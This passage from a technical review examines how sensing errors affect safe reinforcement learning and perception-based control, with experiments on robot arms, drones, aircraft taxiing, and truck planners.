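Liu, Chen and colleagues applied action-conditioned risk gating to simulated glucose control and navigation. The method predicts risk separately for each candidate action, which is more useful for choosing between actions than a single prediction for the current state. If a network predicts a 30% chance of a violation in the current state, the policy still has to learn whether braking would help. If it predicts 2% for braking and 40% for continuing, the policy can compare the two directly. The method replaces the belief with a window of recent history, which for insulin dosing should include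 earlier doses that are still lowering the patient's glucose.

Both kinds of prediction depend on the sensor that produced the training data, as do other methods without an explicit sensing model. If a glucose monitor later starts to read too high, the network underestimates the danger of another insulin dose.

### Hiding the obstacles from a robot arm

*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) varies both what a policy observes and what it is rewarded for. A simulated robot arm has to move its tip past two vertical pillars to reach a goal. The pillars have a radius of 30 mm during training. Their nominal positions are the same in every run, but they drift at random by up to 15 mm. In the hidden condition, the policy receives only the goal's position and the tip's position and velocity. It can learn from experience roughly where the pillars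 are, but it can't observe their drift or size.

The basic reward includes a penalty equal to the distance from the goal in metres, a penalty of 0.05 for every step and a penalty of 0.2 for every step inside a pillar. Collisions don't end the run, so the tip can pass through a pillar and still reach the goal. Hao then added a penalty for proximity. When the clearance d is between 0 and 80 mm, it is

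1.5 × ((80 − d)/80)²

The penalty is 1.5 at the pillar's surface, 0.375 at 40 mm, and zero at 80 mm and beyond. Over 30 seeds, it raised the average minimum clearance from 9.6 to 47.9 mm.

Hao tested the finished policies on larger pillars. The table shows how often they reached the goal without a collision.

| Pillar radius | Without proximity penalty | With proximity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mm (as in training) | 92.5% | 94.3% |
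| 35 mm | 69.3% | 94.3% |
| 40 mm | 32.9% | 94.3% |
| 45 mm | 22.8% | 94.3% |
| 50 mm | 17.2% | 93.5% |
| 55 mm | 9.5% | 89.4% |

The policies can't observe the pillars' size, so they follow the same path whatever the radius. When the radius grows by 25 mm, the average clearance shrinks from 47.9 mm to 22.9 mm. Without the proximity penalty, an increase of 10 mm eliminates the average clearance. At the original size, policies with and without the penalty look almost equally safe, so a test under training conditions would not have revealed the difference.

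The wider path was 19% longer. At the end of training, policies with the proximity penalty also reached the goal less often, in 93.5% of runs compared with 99.0%.

In the full-observation condition, the policy also receives each pillar's clearance, and its height and current position relative to the tip. The following table gives collision rates for the four combinations of information and reward, with 30 seeds for hidden obstacles and 20 for full observation.

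| Information and reward | 30 mm | 40 mm | 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden, no proximity penalty | 6.5% | 66.7% | 90.4% |
| Full, no proximity penalty | 13.5% | 58.2% | 83.1% |
| Hidden, with proximity penalty | 0% | 0% | 5.3% |
| Full, with proximity penalty | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |

Without the proximity penalty, full information made no statistically significant difference at any size, and the policies still collided in 13.5% of runs at the training size. The basic reward is the same whether the tip passes a pillar at 1 mm or at 50 mm, and the shortest path runs along the surface. An accurate sensor lets a policy follow that surface more exactly, but the reward still doesn't favor staying further away. A constraint cost that counts only collisions doesn't favor a margin either, because it is zero at every positive clearance.

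The size of the effect depends on how lightly this task penalizes collisions. An additional step 15 cm from the goal incurs a penalty of 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20, the same as one step inside a pillar, so a shortcut through a pillar can be worth taking. Hao suggests a similar explanation for the 13.5% but did not test it.

Hao also tried raising the collision penalty to 5 and 10 with hidden obstacles, using ten seeds for each. A penalty of 5 left the average clearance almost unchanged at 9.9 mm. A penalty of 10 raised it to 17.3 mm and reduced collisions at the training size from 6.5% to 1.0%, but only 2 of the 10 policies still succeeded safely in at least half of their runs with 55 mm pillars, whereas all 30 policies trained with the proximity penalty did. Hao did not combine the higher penalties with full observation, so the 13.5% is little evidence of how useful full information is when collisions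 are penalized more heavily.

Observing clearance did seem to help policies trained with the proximity penalty. At 55 mm, it reduced the collision rate from 5.3% to 1.2%. This makes sense because a policy that observes its clearance can move further out when a pillar is larger, and the penalty encourages it to do so. But the difference is small and much less certain than the effect of the penalty.

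For comparison, Hao ran a conventional planner that receives the pillars' exact positions and size and steers away from them with a similar formula. The planner never collided and kept a clearance of about 49 mm at every radius. Its paths were 1.22 to 1.46 metres long, while the learned policy's were 0.57 metres.

The policies that can't observe the obstacles avoid the pillars only because training encoded the pillars' approximate location in the network's weights. If someone moved the pillars between runs, these policies would have no way to avoid them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a well-designed reward can replace a sensor.

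### Ignoring sensors that seem to have failed

A policy with several sensors can ignore one that has failed, if the failed sensor can be identified. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) uses a world model's predictions to identify it. A world model is a network that learns how the environment changes. DreamerV3, the RL system in the paper's main tests, trains its policy on runs simulated by this network. At each step, the world model predicts the current situation from the past alone and also estimates it from the past and the new readings together. Surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prediction and the estimate.

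If surprise is abnormally high, the method searches for a set of sensors that gives low surprise and ignores the others. Six sensors have 63 possible sets, so Zollicoffer and colleagues use a faster search that doesn't try them all. They also switch off sensors at random during training, because otherwise a missing sensor would itself cause surprise.

The experiments used the driving simulator CARLA and Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks with a separate constraint cost. The sensor failures included Gaussian noise, occlusion, glare, jitter, colour distortion and delay, and the policy received no information about them. Each result covers 15,000 steps. In Safety Gymnasium, the method generally kept more of its reward under failures than the ordinary agent and an agent trained with missing sensors but unable to choose between sensors. In a CARLA task with a stop sign, it still earned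 high rewards when up to five sensors failed. With Gaussian noise, it performed about as well as an agent trained on such noise.

Zollicoffer and colleagues tested a much wider range of failures than the other experiments did, but their evidence about safety is weaker. In CARLA, they measured only reward. In Safety Gymnasium, they reported the ratio of reward to constraint cost, which can improve while safety gets worse. For example, a policy with a reward of 30 and a cost of 10 has a higher ratio than one with a reward of 10 and a cost of 5, although it commits twice as many violations.

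At least one sensor also remained intact in every test. Heavy fog can affect cameras and LiDAR at the same time, and then even the readings that best match the prediction may be wrong.

A more basic difficulty is that a rare danger is also surprising. Suppose the world model predicts a 1% chance that a pedestrian is in the road, and a working camera raises this to 90%, a surprise of 3.8 nats. A camera with a covered lens leaves the probability at 1% and causes no surprise, so a rule that favours the least surprising sensor would favour the covered camera. The designer can specify sensors that the policy must not ignore, but the policy then loses its protection against failures in those sensors. A bias that develops slowly is also hard to detect this way, because each new reading is close to a prediction that earlier biased readings have already shifted.

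Zollicoffer and colleagues also describe a version for a single sensor. It rejects a reading if the world model can't reconstruct it well, and the policy then acts on the predicted state until acceptable readings return. A car at 20 metres per second would drive 20 metres on prediction alone during a one-second failure. Relying on prediction may be safer than following a corrupted image, but the model can't predict a pedestrian who steps into the road during that second.

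### Choosing when to take a reading

Sensing can also be an action that interrupts the task. An underwater robot may have to surface to find out where it is, and a vehicle may need to stop for an accurate position fix. Constrained RL can learn when to take these fixes by minimising their number while keeping the probability of failure below a limit.

Suppose the standard deviation of a robot's position error is 0.1 metres after 1 metre of travel and grows with the square root of the distance since the last position fix. If a wall is half a metre to one side and the robot may have at most a 1% chance of being past it, the standard deviation can reach 0.21 metres, so the robot needs a fix every 4.6 metres. With a full metre of clearance, it can travel 18.5 metres between fixes. Doubling the clearance quadruples the allowed distance, so a constant interval would either waste readings in open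 areas or be unsafe near walls.

A policy that minimises the number of position fixes will wait until it reaches the limit before taking one, for the same reason that reward-maximising policies leave no slack in their constraints. If the position error grows twice as fast as it did in training, the probability of being past the wall just before a fix is 12% instead of 1%. The robot can discover the faster growth only by taking a fix, which the policy has learned to do as rarely as possible.

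A different simplification is to sense at every step but treat the most likely state as certain. In some simulations this works as well as a full POMDP policy, and a calculation shows why. Suppose an aircraft may have an engine fault. Diverting to another airport has a penalty of 10, and continuing with a fault has a penalty of 100. The two choices have the same expected penalty when the probability of a fault is 10%, so a policy that minimises the expected penalty diverts above 10%. A policy based on the most likely state diverts only above 50%, so the two policies choose differently only when the probability is between 10% and 50%.

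With a monitor that is right 95% of the time, the probability of a fault is 68% after an alert and 0.6% otherwise. The POMDP policy and the policy based on the most likely state both divert after every alert and continue otherwise, so a simulation would find no difference between them. With a monitor that is right 80% of the time, the probability of a fault after an alert is 31%. The policy based on the most likely state never diverts and has an average cost of 10, while the POMDP policy still diverts after every alert and has an average cost of 4.6.

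A policy that accounts for uncertainty and one that treats its state estimate as certain can perform equally in a simulation because the readings were enough to determine the best action in almost every case, or because the best action was the same for all likely states. They also tend to perform alike if no action provides extra information, since the policy that treats its estimate as certain assigns no value to another reading. Equal performance in a simulation therefore doesn't mean that uncertainty can be ignored.

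### What independent Gaussian noise leaves out

Gaussian noise is easy to add and has only one setting to vary, but most of the errors described in the first section don't resemble it. The most important difference is that the simulator usually draws an independent error for each value at each step, so the errors tend to cancel out, unlike a constant bias.

Independent noise can also be too severe. If a policy calculates a vehicle's speed from two positions taken 0.1 seconds apart, each with noise of 0.5 metres, the error in speed has a standard deviation of 7 metres per second, far more than the usual speed in a car park. A constant bias in position causes no error in speed. The same noise level can therefore overstate the error in one quantity and understate it in another, so it can't serve as a general measure of sensor quality.

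Missed obstacles hardly ever occur in these tests. Keswani and Bhattacharyya scaled a sensor range of 50 metres to values between 0 and 1, so noise of 0.1 corresponds to 5 metres. If the 120 rays are evenly spaced around the vehicle, a side-on car 10 metres away covers about nine of them. The chance that all nine readings are at least 5 metres too long is about one in 16 million, which is much lower than the rate at which real detectors miss whole objects.

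Phantom obstacles appear at almost every step. When the true distance along all 120 rays is 30 metres, the shortest noisy reading averages about 17 metres. A policy that becomes more cautious whenever something seems close could therefore do well in this test and still fail with a detector that misses cars. Keswani and Bhattacharyya acknowledge that they tested only Gaussian noise and that more realistic corruption still needs study.

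Simulations of dropped frames have a similar problem. At five frames per second, if a simulator drops each frame independently with 5% probability, a one-second gap should occur in only about one 20-second episode in 35,000. A lorry that blocks the view can easily cause such a gap.

Liu, Guo and colleagues showed in worst-case tests that consistent errors can be much more harmful than random ones of the same maximum size. Experiments could cover much of the range between random and worst-case errors by adding a constant bias, errors that persist for a second or more, and missed detections that depend on distance. Simulators can produce all three, and the first two need only small changes to the usual noise test.

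### Few seeds and few combined designs

RL can produce quite different policies from the same settings when the random seed changes, so an experiment with few seeds can be misleading. With Hao's collision penalty of 10, 2 of 10 policies remained fairly safe with the largest pillars. If 20% of all policies trained this way are fairly safe, an experiment with four seeds would find none in 41% of cases and at least two in 18%, so one team could conclude that the penalty never works and another that it works half the time.

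For their main results without noise, Keswani and Bhattacharyya compared policies on 1,000 scenes and reported significance tests based on the 1,000 paired results. Such a test can establish that the trained policies differ. Testing the same policies on more scenes can't show whether the method would produce the same difference again, which requires further training runs.

None of these experiments varies the sensor and a risk measure together. Hao's design comes closest, and it shows why such combinations are useful: information had little effect with one reward and apparently some effect with the other. But its proximity penalty is a fixed preference for distance that doesn't depend on how uncertain the policy is. An experiment on risk aversion would train policies to minimize either average cost or CVaR at several levels, each with a good and a poor sensor. If risk aversion compensates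 for poor sensing, it should prevent more accidents with the poor sensor than with the good one. If it prevents the same number with both, it is just making the policy more cautious.

Wei and colleagues' policy takes two weights as inputs, one for reaching the goal and one for avoiding collisions, so an operator can make it more cautious without retraining. With exact sensor readings, the cautious setting reduced collisions from 4.1% to 2.0% and success from 84.7% to 75.3%. At the default setting, the highest noise level reduced success by almost the same amount but raised collisions to 7.8%. They tested caution and noise separately. Running the cautious setting at all four noise levels would show how many of the additional collisions it prevents.

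## Simulations and model checking that trace accidents to sensing errors

Adding noise to every reading shows how many more accidents a policy has, but not which errors caused them. Most errors are harmless. Suppose an aircraft that can climb at 8 m/s needs 50 metres of vertical separation from another aircraft approaching at the same altitude. The climb takes just over 6 seconds. If the camera misses the other aircraft 30 seconds before they meet, it still has many chances to detect it. A miss at 7 seconds can cause a collision. At 3 seconds, even a correct detection comes too late, because the aircraft can climb only 24 metres.

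Average accuracy counts all three misses equally, so two detectors with the same accuracy can have very different collision rates. A more accurate detector can also be more dangerous than a less accurate one if its few errors come at the critical moment.

### The risk of an error in a given state

Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, calculated how dangerous each error is in each state. They left the controller unchanged and trained only the perception network that supplies its state estimate. To calculate the risk, they first replaced the network with a simple random model, which makes error ε in state s with probability π(ε | s). The controller receives s + ε instead of s and acts on it, the system moves to its next state, and the model draws a new error. Mathematically, the errors are the actions of a Markov decision process, so standard methods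 for evaluating a policy also give the future cost of an error:

ρ(s, ε) = CVaR[total future cost, given error ε in state s now and later errors drawn from π]

The calculation runs backwards from the last step and keeps the whole distribution of costs, so CVaR (the mean of the worst outcomes) can be computed at any level. Corso and colleagues use CVaR to protect against errors in π, which is only a guess about a network they have not trained yet.

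The running example is a pendulum that a controller has to keep within 45 degrees of vertical using camera images. When the pendulum leans by 0.2 radians, an estimate of 0.4 still makes the controller push it back towards vertical. An estimate of zero is off by the same amount but is much riskier, because it makes the controller do nothing.

The risk function enters training in two places. The first is the loss that the network minimises:

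loss = ordinary loss + λ · ρ(s, ŝ − s)

The ordinary loss pushes all errors towards zero, and the new term pushes the remaining ones in the less dangerous direction. The second is the choice of training images. Corso and colleagues sample states in proportion to

w(s) = max over ε of ρ(s, ε) − ρ(s, 0)

which is the difference between the worst error and no error. This weight is low where the pendulum is safe anyway and also where it will fall whatever the network reports.

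With 10,000 noisy training images, the risk term raised the average time to failure from 234 steps to 492, out of a possible 500. In a separate test with 50 training examples, weighted sampling raised the average from 152 steps to 500. These are the best results from five CVaR levels. With weighted sampling, the other levels gave averages of 273 to 438 steps. The most pessimistic level gave the worst result in both tests. Corso and colleagues suggest that if the calculation assumes the worst about all later errors, failure seems inevitable in every state, so training no longer pushes the network to be accurate in any of them.

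### The aircraft test

For the main test, they trained a detector on 10,000 images from a flight simulator and ran it in 1,000 simulated encounters. Without any avoidance manoeuvre, every encounter would have ended in a near mid-air collision, defined as separation of less than 50 metres vertically and 100 metres horizontally. The risk function covered only missed aircraft, because false alarms in this setting waste time but don't cause collisions. The table gives averages over three networks per method. Recall is the share of aircraft the network detects, and precision is the share of its detections that are real.

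| Training | Near mid-air collisions | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | baseline | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Risk term in the loss | slightly fewer | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Risk-weighted images | 33% fewer | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Both | 37% fewer | 0.39 | 0.79 |

Recall hardly changed, so comparing only the detectors' accuracy would not have revealed the improvement in safety. Precision did not fall, so the safer networks were not simply reporting aircraft more often.

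Most of the reduction came from the choice of images, which Corso and colleagues made using the ordinary mean of future costs, the risk-neutral case of CVaR. The 37% reduction is therefore good evidence that finding out which errors matter helps, but weak evidence that risk aversion does. It also applies only to nearly head-on encounters between aircraft flying in straight lines.

The risk calculation treats misses as independent given the state. A detector with a recall of 0.38 would then miss an aircraft in ten consecutive images only 0.8% of the time. If misses persist, for example because the aircraft is hard to see against the terrain, the probability of ten in a row could be as high as 62%. The test encounters included some persistence because they ran the actual detector on simulated images, but the weights used in training did not account for it.

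### Risk-driven perception since 2022

A calculation over a grid of states works for a pendulum or two aircraft but not for city traffic. *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how Fan, Lane and colleagues instead ran a detector and a controller in CARLA and scored the results against four rules, on collisions, clearance, unnecessary braking and progress. When a wrong detection led to a violation, they replaced it with the correct detection in training and gave that example a weight equal to the violation score. This method is close to the weighted sampling of Corso and colleagues, although Fan and colleagues describe it as RL.

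They trained three detectors in clear weather and tested them on a new map, with and without fog. A lower collision score is better.

| Training reward | Collision score, clear | Collision score, fog | Accuracy on vehicles ahead in lane, clear | Accuracy on other objects, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 42.8 | 303.6 | 54% | 66% |
| Safety rules only | 25.1 | 47.4 | 84% | 58% |
| Both | 45.7 | 86.1 | 78% | 68% |

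The detector trained only on the safety rules was less accurate on objects outside the lane but had the lowest collision score in both conditions. In clear weather, the detector trained on both rewards was much more accurate on the vehicles ahead than the accuracy-only detector but had a slightly higher collision score. This difference may be due to chance. The score adds up the squared speed at every time step of a collision, so one bad crash can account for most of it, and Fan and colleagues give no margin of error.

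*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) applies a risk function at run time instead. It assumes a contract that lists the states that could have produced each output of the perception network. The method passes the controller the riskiest of the listed states that lie in the safe set. If the network estimates that a car is 0.5 metres from the lane centre and the contract allows an error of 0.2 metres, the controller steers as if the car were 0.7 metres away. The paper proves that the system stays in the safe set as long as the network's outputs satisfy the contract.

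### A sensing model from test results

A risk function ranks errors, but the probability of an accident also depends on how often the network makes each error in each state. The network's test results can be used to estimate these frequencies. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does so for TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line. Its heading estimates on 11,108 labelled images were as follows.

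| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

This table is a sensing model, with one row of observation probabilities for each state. Păsăreanu and colleagues made a similar table for position and combined both with simplified models of the controller and the aircraft's movement. The result is a Markov chain, which gives the probability of each next state from the current one. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, then calculates the total probability of all paths that take the aircraft more than 8 metres from the line or turn it more than 35 degrees, including rare paths that random simulation could miss.

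The published probabilities also show how much the danger of an error depends on the state. If an aircraft on the centre line is heading straight and TaxiNet reports that it has turned left, the controller turns it right. It drifts off the line but can still recover. At the right-hand edge, the same turn takes it off the taxiway. This happens when TaxiNet mistakes the heading and also places the aircraft on the centre line, which has a probability of 0.304 × 0.24, or 7.3%, at each decision. At the left-hand edge, the corresponding accident requires the much rarer mistake of "right" for "straight", and its probability is only 0.8%. The overall heading accuracy of 70% conceals this ninefold difference. (Multiplying the probabilities assumes that errors in heading and position are independent, as the model does.)

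Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a run-time check that rejects an image if the network's internal activations match patterns associated with large errors. About 82% of the images passed, and heading accuracy on those rose to 76%. The calculated accident probabilities also fell.

The probabilities in such a table are only estimates, so they also calculated confidence intervals for the probability of an accident. This took so much computation that they couldn't go beyond four steps within two hours. They ignored errors that never occurred in the data. TaxiNet never mistook "left" for "right" in 2,101 images, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.14% (with 95% confidence).

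### What the calculation assumes about consecutive frames

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the distribution of images never changes and that the test images are independent samples from it, so their Markov chain draws a new error at every step, depending only on the aircraft's current state. The system aborts if ten images in a row fail the run-time check, and the model gives this a probability of 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But if glare causes the first failure, the next nine images will probably fail too.

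Treating frames as independent can make the estimated accident probability too high or too low. For the same error rate, errors that persist across frames make a run less likely to contain any wrong frame but more likely to contain several in a row. Suppose 1% of frames are wrong, a run has 100 frames and an accident requires three wrong frames in a row. The probability of an accident is then about 0.01% if errors are independent, but 1% if each run is either entirely right or entirely wrong. Assuming independence therefore understates the risk for controllers that smooth over single errors.

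*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) relaxed the assumption for TaxiNet by estimating separate sensing models for bright and dark images. TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91% in bright light and 54% in the dark. For an aircraft that probably starts well aligned, the highest probability of an accident over 40 steps was 3.0% in constant bright light and 55.1% in constant darkness. A single model of all the images, which in effect redraws the lighting at every step, gave 30.7%. If half of all runs took place in the dark, the average would be about 29%, so the single model is close to that average. But it overestimates the risk in bright light and underestimates it in the dark, so an airport that used the system only in daylight could reject it because of a risk that comes mostly from darkness.

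Watson and colleagues derive a bound for lighting that changes in an unknown order. If each segment of a run has an accident probability of at most ε, and the aircraft's state at the end of each segment meets the conditions for starting the next, then the accident probability over k segments is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 1% and 30 segments, the bound is 26%. They still model the frames within each segment as independent, so their model does not cover a shadow or a worn stretch of line that confuses the network for several seconds.

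Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* that the grid itself also introduces error, because a detector's performance varies within each cell. In their simulated emergency-braking example, the probability of detecting an obstacle falls from 62% at 30 metres to 38% at 40 metres, so no single probability is correct for the whole range. They therefore give each cell an interval of probabilities. They start with a confidence interval for the cell's average and widen it on both sides by the amount that the detection probability varies across the cell, which they estimate by fitting a smooth curve to all the data.

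Narrow cells contain less variation but also fewer images. If a cell from 30 to 40 metres has 200 images and the network detects the obstacle in half of them, the 95% confidence interval is 50% ± 7 points, and variation within the cell adds another 24 points on each side. For a 2-metre cell with 40 images, sampling error is ± 16 points but variation adds only 5, so the final interval is narrower.

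Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, with a chosen confidence, the true probability of safety lies in the range that the model checker calculates. The proof assumes that the fitted curve captures at least as much variation as the real detector has. In their first test, the simulated detector followed exactly the type of curve they fitted, so the assumption held by design. Their range contained the true value for every cell width. Without the added variation, it did so only for very narrow cells. The intervals allow for wrong error rates, but the model still draws each detection independently. If a car brakes only in frames where it detects the obstacle, independent misses make it brake a little less on average, but a persistent miss stops it from braking at all.

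Better perception may also make little difference if the rest of the system is unreliable. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models vehicles crossing intersections and finds that most of the probability of a serious accident comes from failures of the driving policy. For example, if perception misses 1 hazard in 10,000 and the policy mishandles 1 in 1,000 of the hazards detected, even perfect perception would prevent only about a tenth of the accidents. This conclusion depends on perception failures being rare, whereas TaxiNet gets the heading wrong in 30% of images.

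### Searching for failures in a commercial truck planner

A model checker needs a model with a manageable number of states, which a commercial driving system does not offer. Engineers can instead search the system for failures. Warner, Eddy and colleagues did this for a commercial trucking planner in a simulator, without access to its internal workings (*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, July 2026). Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, supported the study, and three of its employees are co-authors.

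In the test, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck, and the search shifts that vehicle's perceived position at every time step. Warner and colleagues assume Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1 metre plus 2% of the distance along the road, and 0.2 metres plus 0.6% of the distance across it.

They used two search methods. Adaptive stress testing trains an RL policy whose actions are the sensor errors. The policy earns more reward for more probable errors and receives a large penalty if the run ends without a collision, so it searches for the most likely errors that cause a collision. Diffusion-based failure sampling trains a generator of error sequences by repeatedly keeping the 30% of sequences that bring the vehicles closest together and retraining the generator on them.

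| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 9 runs (3%) |

Warner and colleagues attribute five of the nine collisions from diffusion-based sampling to the planner. In the other four, the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could to avoid the collision. The nine collisions involved much more probable errors than the collisions from adaptive stress testing, which tended to repeat a single pattern. The stress-testing policy also added a needless rightward error before the leftward error that caused the collision. Warner and colleagues describe this as a known weakness of RL searches.

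The researchers analysed 300 failures from adaptive stress testing to find out which errors mattered. They used principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a dataset. The lateral errors were similar in all the failures, while the longitudinal errors varied more and formed three groups. The researchers concluded that longitudinal noise affects cut-ins more than lateral noise does.

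The evidence for this is weak. For a vehicle 50 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side, the assumed noise has a standard deviation of 2 metres along the road but only about 0.2 metres across it, so the search could introduce much larger errors along the road. Variation among failures is also a poor measure of importance. If a collision requires one particular lateral error, that error will be the same in every failure, and Warner and colleagues themselves report that an error to the left is necessary. Repeating the search with only one kind of noise at a time would be a more direct test.

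### From a failure to a failure rate

A collision found by such a search proves that the planner can fail in the simulator under errors of that kind. Engineers can replay the run, look for the cause and test a correction. Corso and colleagues note that a search that finds no collision can't guarantee safety. Even the 2,000 random runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 0.15% under the assumed noise, or about one in 670 cut-ins.

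The 94.6% measures how good the search is at causing collisions, not how often trucks have them. To turn search results into a collision rate, an engineer has to weight each collision by the probability of its sensing errors on the road divided by their probability in the search. If a pattern of errors occurs in half of the search runs but in one real cut-in out of a million, each resulting collision counts as 0.000002 of a collision. Failures that the search never produces count as zero, so a search that repeats one pattern can badly underestimate the rate.

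Computing the weights also requires the real error probabilities, which Warner and colleagues did not measure. They treat their noise model as an upper limit set by a safety requirement and argue that a sensor within this limit should be at least as safe as the simulation. That is plausible for independent errors but not for persistent ones. A badly mounted sensor, for example, might place every vehicle 0.4 metres too far to the left. In a single frame, this is an unremarkable error of two standard deviations. Over 50 frames, the noise model makes it e¹⁰⁰ times less likely than no error, although a truck with that sensor would have it on every trip. Estimating a collision rate for the road would therefore require recorded errors from real trucks, including how long each error lasted, and a check that the simulated planner and traffic behave like the real ones. Warner and colleagues do not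 examine how the simulation differs from reality.

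## Trials on physical robots and records of deployed systems

Physical trials include sensing errors that a simulation's designer left out, but flights and drives take time and crashes damage the hardware, so most trials are small. The experimenters also need a second, more accurate sensor to know what happened, as in the Segway trial of a safety filter.

### A nano-drone that adjusts its own risk aversion

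In *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, Liu, Van Kampen and De Croon (2023) trained a 27.5-gram drone to fly to a goal around unfamiliar obstacles and to adjust its risk aversion on the way. Four lasers, pointing forwards, backwards, left and right, measure distances of up to 4 metres. The drone can't detect an obstacle between the beams. A motion-capture system in the room supplies the drone's position and its distance from the goal, and a laptop runs the policy and sends velocity commands by radio.

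The policy uses distributional RL, so its value network predicts the whole range of possible future rewards for each action instead of only the average. To act at CVaR level α, the policy averages the lowest fraction α of the predicted rewards for each action and picks the action with the highest average. At α = 1 it is risk-neutral. Each training episode used a new random α, so a single network can act at any level.

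During a flight, the drone sets α from the spread V of the bad outcomes, which is the mean squared distance of the lower half of the predicted rewards from their median. Liu and colleagues describe the rule as a forecast that adds up the changes in V from step to step. These changes cancel out, however, and with their settings the rule reduces to

α = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + exp(c + V − V₀))

where V₀ is the spread at the start and c fixes the initial α. With c = −5, the drone starts at α = 0.99. If V rises by 5, α falls to 0.55, and if V rises by 8, it falls to 0.14. The drone therefore becomes cautious when the network predicts that things could go badly wrong, and it becomes bold again as soon as the prediction improves.

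The network predicts the spread from the same laser readings that the rest of the policy uses. If a laser misses a pillar and registers open space, the network will probably predict a narrow spread, and the drone will fly less cautiously near the pillar.

Liu and colleagues trained the network in a two-dimensional simulation with random obstacles and laser noise of about 1 centimetre. They then compared the adaptive policy with fixed values of α in 100 new layouts for each number of obstacles.

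| Policy | Collisions, 6 obstacles | Flight time, 6 obstacles | Collisions, 12 obstacles | Out of time, 12 obstacles | Flight time, 12 obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 (risk-neutral) | 30% | 7.89 s | 41% | 2% | 8.05 s |
| α = 0.5 | 19% | 8.46 s | 28% | 6% | 9.46 s |
| α = 0.25 | 17% | 10.23 s | 25% | 8% | 13.23 s |
| α = 0.1 | 15% | 12.52 s | 17% | 24% | 18.52 s |
| Adaptive | 17% | 8.26 s | 15% | 15% | 11.76 s |

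Risk aversion clearly reduced collisions. The adaptive policy was much faster than the most cautious fixed policy and about as safe, though 100 layouts are too few to distinguish collision rates of 15% and 17%. With 12 obstacles, even the most cautious policies collided in about one layout in six. Some of these collisions may have been unavoidable with four beams, but the experiment can't show how many because every policy had the same sensors.

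The real flights took place in three areas of 10 by 10 metres, with artificial trees, boards and cylinders as obstacles. Each policy made 15 flights. The risk-neutral policy crashed in 5 of them, while the adaptive policy and the fixed policy with α = 0.1 never crashed. The adaptive policy took 15% to 20% less time than the fixed one in each area.

If risk aversion made no difference, the chance that all five crashes would occur in the risk-neutral flights would be about 2%. But the flights were not independent, since three of the five crashes happened in the same area from the same starting point. The 15 adaptive flights without a crash are also compatible with a true crash rate of up to 22%, so they don't show that the drone was safer in reality than in the simulation.

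In a further test, every policy got stuck in the corner of a U-shaped obstacle. Liu and colleagues suggest this happened because such shapes were rare in training. Another likely reason is that the policies act only on the current position and readings, so they have no memory of routes already tried, whatever the value of α.

The trial is good evidence about risk aversion when obstacles are partly hidden. It does not show what happens when the drone is also unsure of its own position, because motion capture supplied that position during the flights. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a survey, nevertheless presents this work as a remedy for the poor sensing of very small drones, which it says lack accurate sources such as LiDAR or motion capture.

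### Swift and its recorded perception errors

In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) raced the drone Swift against three human champions on a 75-metre track with seven gates. Swift had to work out its position from its own sensors. It won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time.

Swift's tracking camera combines images with motion measurements to estimate position, velocity and orientation. At racing speed the images blur, and the estimate drifts from the true position. A neural network therefore detects the corners of the gates, whose locations are mapped, and a Kalman filter uses them to correct the drift. The RL policy receives the corrected estimate.

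The training included a step for learning the errors of this perception system:

1. A first policy trained in a simulator that gave it the exact state.
2. This policy flew three runs on the real track, about 50 seconds in total, using exact positions from motion capture. The onboard system recorded its own estimates at the same time.
3. Kaufmann and colleagues subtracted the true values from the recorded estimates and fitted a random model to the differences.
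4. The policy continued its training in a simulator that added errors drawn from this model. A separate model corrected the simulated flight dynamics.

The error model consists of nine Gaussian processes, one for each component of position, velocity and orientation. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves. Each curve drawn from it gives the error for every state of the drone, and the error changes gradually with the state. The simulated estimate therefore drifts as a real one does, unlike in tests that add an independent error at every step.

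To find out how much the recorded data contributed, Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift in simulation with three alternatives: an RL policy trained only with exact states and simple dynamics, an RL policy trained with randomly varied readings and dynamics, and a conventional controller that followed a precomputed path. All three completed the track under ideal conditions. When the simulation included either the recorded perception errors or more realistic dynamics, none of them finished a lap, whereas Swift finished and lost only a little time.

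This comparison favours Swift because the perception errors in the test came from the same model that Swift had trained on, so its sensing model was exactly right and the alternatives had a wrong one. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair and ran another in which the alternatives also had access to the error model. The alternatives then completed more of the track, but Swift was still the only one to finish reliably. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that Swift also accounted for the uncertainty in the error model. The failure of the policy with randomly varied readings suggests that adding noise in training is not enough if the noise has the wrong form.

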